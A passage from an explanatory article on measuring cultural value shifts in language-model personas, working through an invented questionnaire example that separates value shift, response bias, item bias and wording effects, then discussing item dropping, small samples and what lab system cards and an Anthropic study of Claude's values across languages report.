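| D (reverse-keyed) | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

An evaluator who used only the formal wording would rescore item D as 3.4 and 3.6 and average the four items. The averages would be 3.3 under the Swedish cue and 4.3 under the Egyptian one, so she would report a value shift of 1.0.

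The informal wording gives scores of 3.5 and 4.1, a gap of only 0.6. The average gap over both wordings is 0.8, so the formal wording had added 0.2 to the gap.

Averaged over the wordings, the raw answers to A and B rise by 0.8 under the Egyptian cue, the answer to C rises by 1.6, and the answer to D does not change. If only the latent value had risen, the answer to D should have fallen. The forward items rise by 1.07 on average, so the usual formulas give

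value shift = (1.07 − 0) ÷ 2 = 0.53

change in response bias = (1.07 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.53

But item C rises by 0.8 more than A and B. The evaluator matches the personas on the other items and finds the same excess at every level of tradition, so she treats C as biased. Without C, the remaining forward items rise by 0.8, and both estimates fall to 0.4.

The original gap of 1.0 therefore has four parts:

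| Source | Size | Contribution to the gap of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Value shift | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Change in response bias | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Item bias in C | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Artifact of the formal wording | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Response bias contributes half its size because it raises the score on three of the four items and lowers it on the other. The bias in C contributes a quarter of its size because C is only one of the four items.

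The estimated value shift is 0.6 with the formal wording and 0.2 with the informal one, an average of 0.4. If the evaluator wants to generalize to other wordings, she has a sample of only two, and the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −2.1 to 2.9. Ten wordings with the same spread would narrow it to between 0.2 and 0.6. With only two, she should limit her claim to the wordings she used.

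The result also depends on item D, because the same averages would arise if response bias had not changed, the latent value had risen by 0.8 and the cue had biased item D by −0.8. More reverse-keyed items would help to decide between these explanations. If the averages for five new ones also stayed level, a single change in response bias would be a simpler explanation than six separate item biases of the same size.

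If the gap between the control cues was close to zero, the evaluator could report that the Egyptian cue, in these two wordings, made the personas' questionnaire answers more traditional. The shift would be about 0.4 points if item D is unbiased, and about 0.8 points if response bias did not change. She could extend the claim beyond questionnaires if the model's advice also gave parents' wishes more weight under the Egyptian cue, and if more traditional personas gave that advice more often.

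### Dropped items, anchors and small samples

Dropping item C may remove a real cultural difference. Suppose C is about obeying one's parents and, in surveys, real Swedes and Egyptians differ on it by the same unusually large amount. The evaluator should still leave C out of the estimate of general attachment to tradition, but report it separately as an accurate part of the portrayal. If she considers obedience to parents part of tradition, she can also report the average over all four items, as long as she calls it a difference in answers and not a shift in a latent value.

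An evaluator who is free to drop items can choose the ones that give the result she wants. Meyer and colleagues found that selecting items can create a model's apparent psychological profile. The evaluator should therefore fix the rule for dropping items before she sees the answers, and publish the estimates with and without the dropped items. She also needs to allow for chance, because if she tests 24 unbiased items at the usual 5% level, she can expect to flag about one of them.

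The choice of anchors is harder to defend. In the invented example, A and B serve as anchors because they agree with each other, but the cue may have biased both by the same amount. An evaluator who is unsure can repeat the analysis with different anchors and report the range of results.

Small samples limit every step. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that standard errors for grouped data need about 50 groups. When the groups are 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *GYROval* also cites a calculation that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% probability takes about 1,000 items. The smallest detectable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so *GYROval*'s 225 scenarios are enough to detect a difference of about 6 points. An evaluator who finds no item bias with four or even 24 items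 should report how large a bias she could have missed.

### What laboratories and official bodies report

No AI laboratory's system card or official evaluation from 2026 appears to report this combination of checks for a cultural value test. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists tests of political even-handedness, social bias in question answering, election integrity and multilingual knowledge, but none of cultural values. The sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on harmful requests, teenage users, images and jailbreaks don't include one either. NIST's report recommends statistical models that, much like the model above, separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, but it applies them to tests with correct answers.

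The closest study from an AI lab is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. It covers 309,815 conversations in 20 languages in which users gave one of three Claude models a subjective task. Claude labelled each conversation for 339 values, and the researchers condensed the labels into four axes, such as warmth versus rigor. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Claude's replies leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most toward rigor in English and Russian.

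This is evidence about real behavior, which questionnaires can't provide, and the controls rule out some simple explanations, such as Hindi speakers asking about different subjects. But the four axes capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values, and the article describes no test of whether the same values go together in every language. The labels could also be biased. If Claude more readily labels a polite phrase as warm in Hindi than in English, the Hindi replies will seem warmer even if they are no warmer than the English ones. Bilingual readers could check this by labelling a sample of replies and their translations.
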